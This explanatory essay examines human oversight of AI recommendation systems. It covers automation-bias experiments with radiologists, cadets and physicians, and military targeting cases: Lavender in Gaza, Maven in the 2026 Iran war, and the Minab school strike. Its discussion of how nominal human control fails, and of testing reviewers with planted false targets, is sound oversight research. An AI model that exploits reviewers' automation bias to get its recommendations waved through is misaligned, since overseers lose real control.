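Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the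 suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

This comes close to testing situation understanding, because the evidence was on the screen and the readers had the training to interpret it. Even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

General knowledge of AI has a less straightforward effect. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations,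 compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

A little knowledge therefore seems to make people rely on AI more. But the figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a lower rate of changed answers is not always better. People also changed their answers more often in harder rounds, which gave them less time and used pictures that hid more of the aircraft. Because both changed together, the experiment cannot show how much a few extra seconds would have helped.

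An experiment on hiring shows one way in which oversight can fail. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with the help of simulated AI that preferred some races to others. Even when the bias was only moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a different result. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), which is part of the centre, reports that the professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier described the overseers as having "largely ignored AI advice". Both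 descriptions can be true if the professionals seldom followed either AI.

These professionals were clearly free to choose and did not simply follow the machine's advice, yet they rejected unfair advice no more often than fair advice. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, which suggests that some of the remaining bias came from the overseers.

How often people overrule a system is a poor measure of their control over it. Suppose 5 per cent of a system's recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer rejects one in ten at random. The reviewer looks active but rejects, on average, 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one. A better measure is how much more often people reject wrong recommendations than correct ones.

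### Where oversight worked better

Some groups are better at rejecting wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

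The cadets also paid attention to how reliable the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education in military decisions and AI contributed to this, but say they cannot prove it.

Other explanations are possible. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds against 52 per cent for the civilians, who did barely better than chance. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but it cannot remove every difference between volunteers at a military academy in 2025 and members of the public in 2022.

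Training did not seem to make the cadets more willing to accept good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the civilians in 45.1 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. The number of trials suggests that this included people whose first answer already agreed with it.

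A reviewer who distrusts every output has no more control over the result than one who trusts every output, and rejecting correct advice can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it.

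The clearest evidence that oversight can improve comes from a second trial with doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

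The researchers assigned the doctors to the two groups at random, so the evidence that these cues caused the improvement is stronger than Kahn and colleagues' evidence that training caused the cadets' results. The lights warned the doctors about particular answers, which their general training had not done. In NATO's terms, this improves system understanding, although a display without such a warning could still meet HFM-330's example requirement.

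However, the ratings came from three other language models. If those models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light may be green for a wrong answer, and the doctor may check it less carefully than they would without the light. A doctor who just follows the light is trusting several models instead of one. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to include errors that the light fails to flag.

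Employers also control many of the pressures that make people defer to a machine. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives only providers the duty to enable awareness of automation bias.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a program the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Intelligence officers told the magazine they had spent about 20 seconds on each person the program marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army disputed this and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

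*How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites an estimate by the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey that only about 90 per cent of the targets identified were legitimate. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman the program had listed by mistake, but not a man it had misidentified as a militant. According to +972, officers had the formal power to reject a target but did not have time to find grounds for doing so.

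Kahn and colleagues consider the reports that officers decided within seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. If they are right, giving an officer more time to review a file would change little, because the rules would still allow the officer to approve a doubtful target. The commanders who set the rules would have control, and an assessment that covered only the reviewing officer would miss them.

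Küsters and Conradie argue that the United States and Israel both formally satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement, since people can approve or veto each target that AI proposes. They think incentives, opaque software and resistance to accountability make genuine control improbable. Their evidence on military practice comes largely from press investigations and commentary, so it supports a serious suspicion that human control is nominal but is weak as a measure of how much control people have.

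### A thousand targets in a day

American forces used AI at a much faster pace in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines data and helps identify targets. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Kahn and colleagues write that Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took.

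If one team had reviewed 1,000 targets in turn over 24 hours, it would have had 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes per target, and a hundred teams almost two and a half hours. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war started. The pace of the strikes therefore does not show by itself whether reviewers had enough time.

The number of reviewers matters more, and software like Maven can reduce it. A targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war had more than 2,000 people. Before 2026, an American army corps using Maven matched that cell's performance with 20. If 20 people had reviewed the 1,000 targets in two twelve-hour shifts, the ten on duty would each have had about 14 minutes per target. If every target had needed two separate reviews, they would have had about seven minutes per review.

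An average also does not show how reviewers divide their time. A radar station that analysts have watched for years may need no more than two minutes, while a building whose use has changed may need more than half an hour.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission put the total death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

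Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the causes were flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, a longer list than Erfan's headline suggests. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Newsweek adds ignored warnings to the causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

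Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Anthropic's model Claude, as part of Maven, had identified the school as a target. They offer thin support for this, citing a newsletter and a Guardian article whose headline says that AI "got the blame" and that the truth is "far more worrying". In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

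David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because a person may have approved a recommendation based on old data. Even if Petraeus is right, that person may not have had control in practice. A reviewer with half an hour, full authority to refuse and excellent training could still see no reason to stop the strike if she had only photographs from before the building became a school. More time would help only if she could order new photographs or consult someone who knew the town.

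If Newsweek is right about the warnings, the failure was partly organisational, because somebody had relevant information and nobody with the power to stop the strike acted on it. If reviewers accepted Maven's recommendation without opening a recent photograph they already had, automation bias would be a better explanation, and it would need a different remedy.

The public cannot yet tell which of them occurred. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, but it had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the investigation's findings. The public therefore has no official account of who approved the target, how long they spent on it, what Maven showed them and whether anyone objected, so it cannot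 judge whether the person who approved the strike had real control and made a terrible mistake, or lacked control and would just be convenient to blame.

US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A program that compares each target with new images could have caught an error like this one. If the program instead read the same outdated files, it would probably repeat the error, and the matching result might make the human reviewer more confident.

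### Testing the people as well as the equipment

The frameworks help diagnose these failures, since missing gauges, old photographs and hurried reviews all correspond to conditions on the lists. But the trials with doctors and radiologists show that people can have the information, time and authority and still follow bad advice. Checking a system against a list of conditions can therefore show that control is missing, but confirming that people have control also requires testing how they behave when the machine is wrong.

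Such a test should include good advice as well as bad, and compare the results with what the same people achieve without the machine. It should also resemble the real work, which few experiments do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. None of the experiments above, for example, put participants under a commander who wanted a target approved quickly.

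Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors at work than in tests, because errors at work are rarer. The AI was wrong in half of the doctors' cases with planted errors and in 30 per cent of the later mammograms, and an army would be unlikely to buy a system that failed so often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

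An army could reduce this problem by mixing a few false targets into routine reviews, with safeguards to keep them from reaching a weapon. If a reviewer handled 50 targets a day and one in a hundred was planted, she would see a planted target every two days. She would need 118 working days to catch 59 in a row, the number needed in the truck test to show an error rate below 5 per cent. Testing a whole team would be faster, but a good average could hide one reviewer who approves everything.
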